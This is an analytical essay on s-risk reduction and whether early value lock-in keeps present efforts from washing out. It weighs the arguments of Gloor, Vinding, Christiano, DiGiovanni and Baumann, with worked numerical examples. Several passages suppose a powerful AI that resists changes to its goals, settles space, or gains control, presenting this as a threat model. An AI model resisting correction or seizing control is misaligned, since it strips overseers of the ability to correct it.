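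This work matters only if its results reach the developers of the AI systems that later hold power, and those developers use them. The results need to last only until then, because an AI that preserves its goals would keep the trait without further help. There is little evidence yet that traits pass from one model to its successors, so researchers may have to persuade developers again with each new generation.

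An early lock-in date favours this work because the decisive systems will probably resemble today's. If lock-in is a century away, the methods may be useless by then, and other people will have had longer to solve the same problems. DiGiovanni notes that these problems deserve priority only if they might otherwise go unsolved. However, if lock-in is only two or three years away, there might be too little time to finish the research and get developers to adopt it.

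General work on AI alignment is a less reliable way to reduce s-risks. It could prevent an uncontrolled AI from running vast numbers of suffering simulations, but it could also help a sadistic ruler control powerful AI, or turn a complete failure of alignment into a near miss. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that alignment work reduces s-risks under a wide range of assumptions.

### Spreading norms against causing suffering

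An s-risk can occur only if the agents who hold most of the power are not motivated enough to prevent it. So when lock-in happens, those agents need to hold a norm against causing large-scale suffering. If lock-in is ten years away, most of them are already adults, and campaigners might do best to approach people in AI companies and governments. If it is 200 years away, the norm has to pass through several generations, and broad public support may matter more than the views of today's officials.

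Some norms would be harder to maintain than others. DiGiovanni observes that people throughout history have wanted wrongdoers to suffer, and expects this to persist unless people argue against it. A campaign against retribution might therefore lose its effect soon after the campaigners stopped. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings could also backfire, because a society that values digital minds might create far more of them, some with miserable lives. A norm against risking extreme suffering avoids part of this problem, and DiGiovanni suggests it as a fairly safe way to prepare later people.

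Whether spreading better norms matters depends on how lock-in happens as well as when. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), jonleighton and david-veldran argue that aligning powerful AI with present values could lock in present moral blind spots. On this view, spreading better norms is urgent if alignment is about to succeed. Lukas Gloor points out in the Center on Long-Term Risk's case for prioritising AI that if alignment fails, human values may not affect the AI's goals. In that case, a campaign could change almost everyone's mind without affecting what gets locked in.

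### Building institutions and agreements

According to DiGiovanni, work on institutions helps most if the conditions for s-risks are unlikely to become locked in soon, or if nobody can prevent lock-in directly. One aim is to make politics less polarised, so that opposing groups compromise more often. A small party that cares about digital minds might then trade its votes on taxes for a ban on creating minds that suffer. Stable democracies may also be better at keeping sadistic people out of power.

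For this work to last, a way of making decisions that can respond to unforeseen problems has to survive. It may outlast the organisation that introduced it. Gloor's example is the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War but contributed to the founding and charter of the United Nations. But institutions usually take a long time to build, so a very early lock-in would leave most of this work unfinished.

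Agreements between AI developers are an exception. Competing developers have little reason to pay for safety measures that prevent rare disasters but do not improve ordinary performance. They could agree to adopt such measures together, or to train their AI systems to bargain by compatible standards. An eight-year agreement is enough if lock-in is eight years away, but if it is two centuries away, successive governments and companies would have to renew the agreement many times.

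Research on AI policy can also be designed for an early lock-in date. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* recommends studying questions that other AI governance work may neglect, such as the treatment of animals and the possibility of artificial suffering. If governments are about to write rules for AI that will be hard to change, even a small research field could affect what those rules include.

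### Saving knowledge, people and money for later

Knowledge, trained researchers and money have no effect on s-risks until somebody uses them. They have to last until there is a good opportunity, stay with people who want to reduce suffering, and be used before the point of no return. DiGiovanni notes that people acting later will have more information than we do but less time to prepare.

A distant lock-in date generally favours saving, but only if the savings' yearly growth rate exceeds the yearly risk of losing them. Suppose a fund earns 5 per cent a year after inflation. Each year there is a 3 per cent chance that lock-in happens before anyone spends the money, and a 3 per cent chance that new managers abandon the fund's purpose. The expected amount available for reducing s-risks then falls by about 1 per cent a year, even though the fund keeps growing. Without the risk of lock-in, it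 would rise by about 2 per cent a year.

People who expect values to be locked in soon can still build capacity, but it has to be useful sooner. In *How I'm thinking about the next 3 years*, Dupuis (2026) plans for the next 100 million seconds, or just over three years, before an expected "discontinuity". Dupuis recommends bringing people who care about suffering into governments and AI companies, preparing them to act together, and helping them become skilled with AI tools. All of these could be useful within a few years, unlike an endowment that pays out in 2060.

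The people who use these resources might also have help from AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses when it makes sense to leave problems until aligned AI can work on them. The difficult question of which digital minds can suffer could be left until then, because better-informed AI advisers might answer it quickly. But people would have to decide who controls those advisers first.

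### Choosing between short-lived and lasting effects

Suppose a funder must choose between two efforts. Effort A, perhaps a method for training one company's current models, has an initial effect of 10 and a half-life of 10 years. Effort B, perhaps a change in a widely held norm, has an initial effect of 3 and a half-life of 200 years. The effect remaining after T years is 10 × 2<sup>−T/10</sup> for A and 3 × 2<sup>−T/200</sup> for B.

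| Years until lock-in | Effect left from A | Effect left from B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 18.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.1 |

B is better than A if lock-in is more than about 18 years away. If B took 30 years to have any effect, A would be better if lock-in came at any time before then, even though little of A's effect would be left by year 30.

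A can be the better choice even if lock-in will probably take more than 18 years. Suppose lock-in will come after either 5 years or 100. A has the higher expected effect as long as the earlier date has a probability above about 34 per cent, because A would achieve so much more in the early case. A funder who can support both might reasonably do so, especially if there are soon few good ways to spend more money on A.

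There is a similar dispute about AI timelines. A commenter on the forum post *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should focus on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon. Less will have changed by then, so it is easier to design work that fits the situation. The commenter also thinks these scenarios are more dangerous, so there is more to gain by working on them. MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, dispute the assumption that early scenarios offer more leverage. In the example above, the commenter's reasons would support a higher estimate of A's initial effect, but not a faster fade for B.

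### Gloor and Vinding on whether to prioritise AI

Lukas Gloor and Magnus Vinding both give priority to reducing suffering, but they disagree about whether this means focusing on AI. Gloor wrote his Center on Long-Term Risk essay in 2016 and last updated it in 2019. His argument is roughly this:

1. People may well create human-level AI this century, and AI could become far more capable than humans soon afterward.
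2. Such an AI would be indifferent to suffering unless its developers gave it the right goals.
3. It would resist changes to its goals.
4. It would probably settle space to gain resources, and might create vast numbers of minds that suffer.
5. If nobody creates such an AI, the good that people achieve in the coming decades will "dilute" as societies change or collapse.
6. People who want to reduce suffering should therefore focus on futures that AI controls.

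The fifth step is the washing-out objection. Gloor accepts it for most other work and treats influence over AI as the exception.

Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) criticises Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph. He thinks Gloor confuses cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals in general. Gloor imagines a spam filter so intelligent that it takes over the planet to stop people from sending spam, and Vinding compares its sudden appearance to a Bugatti turning up in the Stone Age. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would be no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. Better machines depend on mines, factories and transport as well as clever designs, so he expects AI to improve gradually along with the rest of the economy.

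Vinding also doubts that a highly capable AI would have a single goal. To do many different things, it would need many subsystems with their own aims, and these might eventually override the original goal, much as competing drives do in people. Even if an AI did have one goal, he sees no clear reason to expect it to preserve its values better than a human civilisation would.

Gloor and Vinding both relied on evidence about AI that is now badly out of date. Gloor cited programs that had learned to play Atari games and Go. Vinding wrote that using computers to improve computers had not caused runaway growth, and that computers could not hold meaningful conversations or learn quickly from a few examples. AI systems can now do both, and METR's October 2026 assessment tentatively attributed most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. This is strong evidence against Vinding's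 expectation of gradual progress in AI itself. It is much weaker evidence that one system will outgrow all the others, or that it will keep a single goal.

Vinding has since restated part of his argument so that it depends less on slow progress. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, he argues that values could also become locked in through slow growth, and that people might then have a better chance of succeeding and of avoiding accidental harm. Even if AI develops quickly, many systems might grow together, and anyone trying to influence the one that will rule has to guess in advance which it will be. Laws, institutions and shared values could affect many systems at once, so he recommends working on these and building up money and skills that can be put to different uses later.

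Gloor has since proposed, more narrowly, that AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from becoming spiteful or reckless in conflicts, which might help even if alignment fails. He still thinks goal-directed agents offer unusually predictable influence over the future, but he allows that it may be too early to design some of the safeguards, because nobody yet knows what the decisive systems will look like. He also thinks changes in society's values will have a lasting effect only if humans stay in control.

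Most of their original disagreements would remain even if they agreed on a date for human-level AI:

| Question | Gloor | Vinding | Is it about timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI match human abilities? | Plausibly this century | One ability at a time, with some perhaps taking centuries | Yes |
| How quickly will AI then surpass humans? | Perhaps within a year, perhaps over decades | Gradually, along with the wider economy | Yes |
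| Will one AI system gain control? | It might | Highly unlikely | No |
| Would it preserve its goals? | Very probably | No clear reason to think so | No |
| Is AI-led settlement of space the main source of future suffering? | Yes | Human-led settlement is at least as great a risk | No |

An early date would strengthen Gloor's case only if lock-in happened through an AI system's goals. If a human government used AI to secure permanent control in 2035, the values of its leaders and the limits on their power would matter more. That would favour some of the work Vinding recommends, although he considers such an early date unlikely.

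Vinding also uses illustrative probabilities to explain how much he and Gloor disagree. He divides Gloor's argument into eight steps and multiplies their probabilities. If each step is between 93 and 99 per cent likely, as he supposes Gloor thinks, the whole argument has a 77 per cent chance of being right. With Vinding's own probabilities, the chance is about one in 26 million. If each step is 75 per cent likely, the chance is 10 per cent, and if each is 50 per cent likely, it is 0.4 per cent. Vinding concludes that even people fairly close to Gloor's view should not let these scenarios dominate their priorities.

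That conclusion also depends on how much each kind of work could achieve. Suppose AI work helps only if Gloor's scenario occurs, and other work helps only if it does not. If the scenario has a 10 per cent probability, AI work is better if it would achieve more than nine times as much in that scenario as the other work would in the alternatives. If the probability is 0.4 per cent, AI work would have to achieve about 250 times as much. Gloor could accept the 10 per cent figure and still recommend AI work, since he thinks that what people can achieve without AI is small by comparison.

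The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* takes a position between the two. It recommends taking AI seriously without letting it dominate everything else. It favours building a research field that would be useful in many scenarios, while staying ready to act more directly if AI advances quickly.

### Acting as if influence is possible

Baumann also gives extra weight to scenarios in which people can achieve more. In *How can we influence the long-term future?*, he calls it a "frustrating conclusion" that values will probably change many times before the world reaches a steady state, leaving present people with little lasting influence. He doubts that a steady state is near and thinks some form of this conclusion is fairly likely. But if it is true, most choices make little difference to the long-term future anyway, so he suggests planning for the cases in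 which it is false. He describes three:

- A steady state is close after all.
- Technology soon speeds up change so much that thousands of years' worth of history happen within a short time, while people alive today can still affect the result.
- Some changes in values last long enough to reach even a distant steady state.

A reader questioned the second case, arguing that if events start moving much faster than humans can, the most likely reason is that humans have lost most of their power. The reader also asked why it would be easier to set up a good society of digital minds than to ensure that our own society goes well for the next 1,000 years. Baumann replied that humans might use AI as a tool and stay in charge, or that the starting conditions of a digital society might be unusually easy to shape, but he was unsure how strong these arguments were.

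Of the three cases, the first favours efforts like A, which achieve a great deal before they fade, and the third favours efforts like B. Baumann suggests moral advocacy for the third case. When pressed about the first, he speculated that a steady state 30 to 40 years away might offer the best opportunity, because it is more probable than one in the next few years but still close enough to influence.

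Baumann worries that his reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Such reasoning can justify almost anything if someone imagines a large enough reward. Baumann does not think his three cases are that far-fetched, but he warns against giving such arguments too much weight.

How serious the worry is depends on the probabilities. Suppose a project would prevent 100 units of suffering if lock-in is near, which has a 10 per cent chance, and one unit if lock-in is far off, which has a 90 per cent chance. The near case then accounts for 10 of the project's 10.9 expected units of suffering prevented. Acting on a 10 per cent chance is ordinary prudence, like buying insurance. If the chance were one in a billion and the possible benefit a trillion times larger, the calculation would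 have the same form, but the result would depend almost entirely on two numbers that nobody can check.

Baumann's argument supports giving early lock-in scenarios more weight than their probability alone would suggest, but those scenarios may still not happen. An organisation that spends all its money by 2030 because its work would matter most if lock-in were close will have none left if lock-in is centuries away.

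### Delaying lock-in

People who want to reduce suffering could also try to postpone lock-in. A delay would give them more time to do research and persuade people, but it would also give their earlier work more time to fade. Suppose a movement starts with no influence, gains one unit each year, and its influence has a half-life of 20 years. After 10 years, it has about 8 units. If lock-in is delayed until year 30, it has about 19, but only about 4 of them come from the first decade's work.

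The delay helps because the movement gains influence faster than it loses it. With these numbers, that holds as long as the movement has fewer than about 29 units. If it already had 50, perhaps because the head of the leading AI company happened to share its values, a 20-year delay would reduce its influence to about 39. A movement that is only beginning therefore has reason to prefer a later date, while one with unusually good access to the people in charge may have reason to prefer an earlier one.

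Other groups would use the extra time too. A delay might let an authoritarian government catch up with its rivals, or give the public time to become more concerned about digital minds. Gloor points out that if the first team to build a superintelligence restricts the system's abilities, less careful teams may catch up. DiGiovanni describes a case in which lobbying for and against space exploration cancels out. Campaigns for and against a pause in AI development could be wasted in the same way, even though both sides might prefer a compromise, such as continued development with stronger safeguards against worst-case outcomes.

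How much of an early effort's effect survives a delay also depends on what people delay. If they pause AI development for ten years while society changes at its present pace, an effort with a half-life of 100 years loses only about 7 per cent of its effect. If they let AI development continue but postpone lock-in, society may change much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can do much of the work of human researchers. If value drift speeds up as much as technological progress, the same effort would lose half its effect in ten years.

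## Whether the date is really the deciding question

The reply from early lock-in assumes that influence fades while the future stays open, and that whatever influence survives until lock-in then does some good. If influence did not fade, early efforts could matter even without lock-in. And an early date would help only if the surviving influence improved what became fixed. *Thoughts on longtermism* treats the plausibility of a steady state as enough to give present people significant expected influence over the long-term future, but that conclusion depends on the second assumption as well as on the date.

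### Influence that lasts without lock-in

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) argues that influence might stop fading once machines do most of the work. Who was rich 1,000 years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world, and he asks what would have to change for wealth to have a lasting effect. He starts from a deliberately simple model:

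1. People make next year's resources mostly out of this year's, and whoever controls the old resources controls the new ones.
2. Some owners reinvest everything, while others spend part of what they have.
3. The spenders' share shrinks until patient investors own nearly everything.
4. From then on, each investor's share stays the same on average.

Each owner in this model is a set of values rather than a person. If one person's money serves both a concern for animals and a taste for comfort, Christiano counts each part under the value it serves.

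He accepts that the model does not describe the present economy, because the most important resource today is people, and nobody can own the next generation. He gives four reasons why a share of influence shrinks, and thinks machines could remove each of them.

| Today | With human-level machines |
|---|---|
| Children often do not share their parents' values | Owners choose the values of new machines |
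| Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of its income, because most income is wages | Machines do the work, so their owners also receive the income from labour |
| Governments tax and redistribute large fortunes | Machines with the owner's values may have political representation too |
| Owners die, and their successors want different things | A machine manager can share the owner's values exactly and run indefinitely |

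The second row depends on machines replacing workers almost completely. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, points out that a third hammer is worth less than the first two to someone with only two hands. As long as capital is nearly useless without workers, saving more drives down the return on everyone's savings, and capital's share of income falls.

Accidents do not change the model's result. If they destroy 1 per cent of everything each year, all fortunes grow more slowly but the shares stay the same. If other people gain what one owner loses, then someone who owns 1 per cent of the world also owns 1 per cent of the machines that capture such losses, so their gains offset their losses on average.

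A share can stay constant on average and still vary enormously. Suppose that values opposed to large-scale suffering guide the use of 1 per cent of the world's resources, and that in each century this share is equally likely to grow by half or shrink by half. After one century it is either 1.5 or 0.5 per cent, which averages 1 per cent. After ten centuries the possibilities are much further apart:

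| Centuries of growth, out of ten | Final share | Probability | Part of the average it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Under 0.03% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 4–6 | 0.08–0.7% | 66% | 22% |
| 7–8 | 2–6% | 16% | 53% |
| 9–10 | 19–58% | 1% | 24% |

There is an 83 per cent chance that the share has shrunk, but the average is still 1 per cent. A campaign that raised the starting share to 1.1 per cent would raise the average in every later century by the same tenth of a percentage point, so its carry-through would be 100 per cent without any lock-in. If the share kept fluctuating, with its average constant, until one set of values controlled everything, the values that started with 1 per cent would have a 1 per cent chance of winning, or 1.1 per cent with the campaign.

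In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano also discusses a version of the argument based on symmetry, which he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose an AI with its own goals controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divide into 99 groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then each group should end up with as much as the AI on average. The argument fails if the AI has an advantage that no human group can copy.

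### Tomasik's replies

Tomasik first objects that investors do not all earn the same return. Some people bought stock in Google and others in Pets.com, an online pet shop that collapsed in 2000. Index funds, which hold a little of everything, reduce such differences but cannot remove them, because some advantages are not for sale to the general public. People who happened to be close college friends of a future president, for example, gain influence that no fund could have bought. Christiano agrees that each person's actual share could vary a great deal, and says his argument implies only that shares are "static in expectation".

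Upheavals are a more serious problem. Christiano replied to one commenter that wiping out half of all capitalists at random would not change anyone's expected share. But Tomasik points out that wars do not strike at random. People with similar values tend to live near each other, and Germany lost so much in the Second World War partly because of the Nazi regime's values. The model also depends on somebody continuing to enforce property rights, although almost every political institution that once seemed secure has eventually collapsed. A revolution would not necessarily stop AI development either, since armies might continue it.

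A country's size can also affect what happens to its share. When one country seems about to dominate, the others may unite against it or join it. Christiano concedes that his model would fail if 10 per cent of people held some value and everyone else predictably worked together to eliminate it.

These replies reduce a value's expected share only if someone can foresee who will lose. A war that is equally likely to help or hurt a set of values leaves their expected share unchanged. People who want to prevent suffering may be at a foreseeable disadvantage, however, because they will want to spend money on preventing it. If they invest as well as everyone else but spend an extra 1 per cent of their wealth each year, their share halves about every 69 years. To avoid this, they would have to hold off on relieving present suffering for as long as their rivals kept saving.

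Tomasik worries most that the competing values might change. If they stay fixed, he accepts that a larger share today probably means more expected control later, even though nobody can predict the course of events. If most of today's values have disappeared in 1,000 years, we can infer little about the future from a larger share today. Christiano's argument therefore requires each owner's machines to keep the owner's values, though it doesn't require a stable world. Early influence would still have to last until such machines existed, so the date that matters becomes the one when many owners can separately fix their own values, rather than the date of a worldwide lock-in. Christiano calls the idea plausible "though very far from certain", and adds that the transition might instead give much of the world's influence to machines with alien values.

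### When nobody can tell whether an effort helps

Even if an effort's effects last, they may do harm. Cluelessness is the condition of having no idea whether an action will make the world better or worse once all its consequences are counted. In the *Beginner's guide*, DiGiovanni hoped that people could avoid this problem by steering between persistent states or by equipping later generations to act. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is much less hopeful. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

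1. To prefer one action to another for everyone's sake, people need reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If people understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason in either direction.
3. People's understanding of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

If the premises are true, concern for everyone's welfare never favours one action over another. Suppose that a campaign to protect digital minds would prevent 10 units of suffering on some reasonable assumptions but add 6 units on others, because a society that cared about digital minds would create more of them. If there is no evidence for how much weight each set of assumptions deserves, the campaign's expected benefit is a range from −6 to 10. People cannot treat this range as zero, because adding a guaranteed side benefit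 worth 1 unit would only shift it to −5 to 11, and they still could not tell whether the campaign was worth running.

Some critics reply that unknown benefits and harms cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which are larger is no reason to think they are exactly equal, and that discovering a single new risk would upset the balance. Other critics think human judgement is at least slightly better than chance, which would be enough to guide a choice. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone has direct evidence of this for consequences that extend across the cosmos, and suspects that people are biased in which possibilities they think of.

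A third objection is that people manage well enough in everyday life without understanding everything. DiGiovanni replies that people understand everyday situations far better, whereas altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparent benefit into a harm. This seems to me the crux, and it is hard to settle because it depends on how much to infer from a short history of such discoveries. *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends setting the problem aside in practice and preferring simple, robust arguments.

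If values become locked in early, people have to predict events over a shorter period. But they could still misjudge which locked-in state would contain less suffering, and if the effects of their efforts last, so will the harm.

In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, Vinding (2022) argues that people can often choose a good strategy without being able to predict the outcome. He gives the example of chess players, who cannot foresee how a game will go but know not to lose pieces for nothing. He suggests three strategies for reducing suffering: building up the movement and its resources, promoting concern for suffering, and encouraging cooperation. But chess players have learned what works from many finished games, and nobody has seen how even one long-term future turns out. Vinding grants that uncertainty about strategies grows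 with the scale of the aim, though he expects it to remain smaller than uncertainty about outcomes.

Vinding has also asked what would follow if DiGiovanni were right, which he doubts. Someone might give 95 per cent credence to the view that all consequences matter equally, and 5 per cent to the view that only reasonably foreseeable ones matter. If the first view gives no guidance, that person can act on the second. In one of Vinding's illustrative models of the second view, 99 per cent of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, which includes space settlement, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years.

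Vinding, in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, adds that compassion can guide people even when no calculation can. A general who could stop his soldiers from torturing people should do so, whatever he believes about the distant future. These are good reasons to keep reducing suffering, but they weaken the case for giving special priority to s-risks. That case depends on the enormous amount of suffering that might occur after lock-in, most of it beyond a 700-year horizon.

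### When the outcome would have been the same

An effort can also push in the right direction and make no difference. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) divide the value of a state of affairs into its significance (its average value per unit of time) and its persistence (how long it lasts). To work out how much of that value is due to somebody's decision, they also consider contingency, or how things would have turned out without that decision.

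Suppose a ban on creating minds that suffer prevents 10 units of suffering a year and is locked in for a million years, preventing 10 million units in total. If there was a 95 per cent chance that other people would have secured the same ban before lock-in, the campaign for it prevented only 500,000 units in expectation. That may still be worth a great deal, but the campaign cannot be credited with the other 9.5 million just because it succeeded early.

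An early date leaves less time for others to achieve the same reform, but it could also mean that the outcome is already nearly settled. If lock-in is five years away, the governments and companies that will bring it about probably exist already and may have made their most important choices. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes two routes by which values could stabilise, the second of which is competition. If values stabilise that way, the fittest may win whether lock-in comes early or late.

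### When the effort never reaches the people who decide

The people who decide what becomes locked in may be few, and they may be thinking about something else. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill notes that whoever designs a method for allocating star systems might not worry about giving some groups more long-term power than others, although the choice of method would greatly affect who holds it. Such people could determine how much suffering there is in the future without ever discussing it.

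Imagine that a well-run campaign to protect digital minds begins in 2026 and lock-in happens in 2041. By 2034, most voters in the richest countries agree that nobody should create minds that suffer, and by 2036 thirty countries have made it a crime. Public support is stable. If the laws have a half-life of 100 years, about 97 per cent of their expected effect remains in 2041.

That year, the two strongest powers agree to divide the resources of space between them and build AI systems to enforce the agreement forever. Fifty officials and engineers negotiate it in six weeks, mainly to avoid a war. Neither side wants foreign inspectors, so the treaty forbids each from interfering in how the other uses its computers. The laws against creating suffering minds still apply on Earth, where only a tiny fraction of digital minds will ever live. Elsewhere, their treatment depends on the AI systems each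 side sends into space, whose goals two teams of engineers copied from existing military software in 2039.

The campaign achieved its goal, and almost none of its influence faded, but it did not change how minds are treated in space. A few people might have achieved far more by getting one sentence into the military software's specification by 2039. The same campaign might also have achieved far more if the treaty had come 20 years later, giving lawmakers time to extend the ban beyond Earth.

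### Lock-in that is partial or temporary

Lock-in might also cover only part of the world. MacAskill thinks a single country could use AI to lock in its institutions, and that these could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world or kept a stable share of global power. Suppose a country that will control 40 per cent of future resources locks in its values in 30 years, while the rest of the world does so in 1,000 years. An effort with a half-life of 100 years that affected both equally would have a carry-through of about 33 per cent, nearly all of it from the country that locked in early.

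For s-risks, carry-through should be weighted by expected suffering, not resources. If the country that settles early is humane and the others compete violently, the humane country might account for only 10 per cent of expected future suffering, and carry-through would be about 8 per cent. It also matters which issues are settled, since a treaty that settles only borders does nothing to preserve earlier work on digital minds.

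A freeze in values may also end. If values froze in 30 years, stayed frozen for 500 and then began to drift again, an effort with a half-life of 100 years would keep 81 per cent of its effect throughout the freeze, but only 2.5 per cent would remain five centuries after the freeze ended. A freeze that short would not count as value lock-in, and it would help little if most of the suffering came afterwards, for example because large-scale settlement of space began only then.

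Meeting aliens would probably end lock-in much later than that. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and three co-authors, models "loud" civilisations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. If such civilisations will fill the universe early in its history, any species that finds it still empty must have appeared before then, which would explain why humans appeared so early. Data constrain each of the model's three parameters to within about a factor of four, and Hanson and his co-authors use these parameters to estimate when we will meet such aliens.

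If Hanson's rough estimate that we will meet aliens in a billion years is right, aliens might limit how long early influence lasts after lock-in, but they are no reason to think it will fade before lock-in. The values people lock in could also affect how the meeting goes, since a civilisation whose AI systems bargain without threats might be less likely to end up in a destructive war.

### When the date does decide

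The claim that washing out has force only if the future stays open for long needs two corrections. Influence that keeps a constant expected share does not wash out even in an open future. And when influence does fade, an early lock-in can preserve it without making it useful. A more defensible claim is that, for efforts whose effects fade over decades or centuries, the date of lock-in largely decides whether they matter, provided that:

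- lock-in fixes whatever determines most future suffering, and lasts;
- the effort reaches the people or systems that settle the outcome before the point of no return;
- the outcome would otherwise have been different;
- there is better reason to expect the effort to reduce suffering than to increase it.

Suppose an effort has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the people who decide and, if it does, a 40 per cent chance of changing the outcome. A change is 60 per cent likely to reduce suffering and 40 per cent likely to increase it by the same amount, for a net expected benefit of 20 per cent. Multiplying 30, 40 and 20 per cent gives 2.4 per cent of what the effort would achieve if everything went well, before any fading, which the table also includes.

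| Half-life | Lock-in after 30 years | Lock-in after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.9% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 years | 2.4% | 2.2% |

If the effect of an effort has a half-life of 100 years, the early lock-in date makes the effort over 800 times as valuable as the later one does, but with a half-life of 10,000 years the date hardly matters. If a change were equally likely to reduce or increase suffering, the effort's expected value would be zero whatever the date or half-life.

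The chance of reaching the people who decide may depend on the date. If an effort's influence has a half-life of 100 years, the effort might have a 10 per cent chance of reaching those people within 15 years and a 50 per cent chance within 50. Lock-in after 15 years would then preserve 90 per cent of its influence but give it only a 9 per cent overall chance of counting. Lock-in after 50 years would preserve 71 per cent and give it a 35 per cent chance. The earlier date is therefore worse for this effort, even though it preserves more of the influence.
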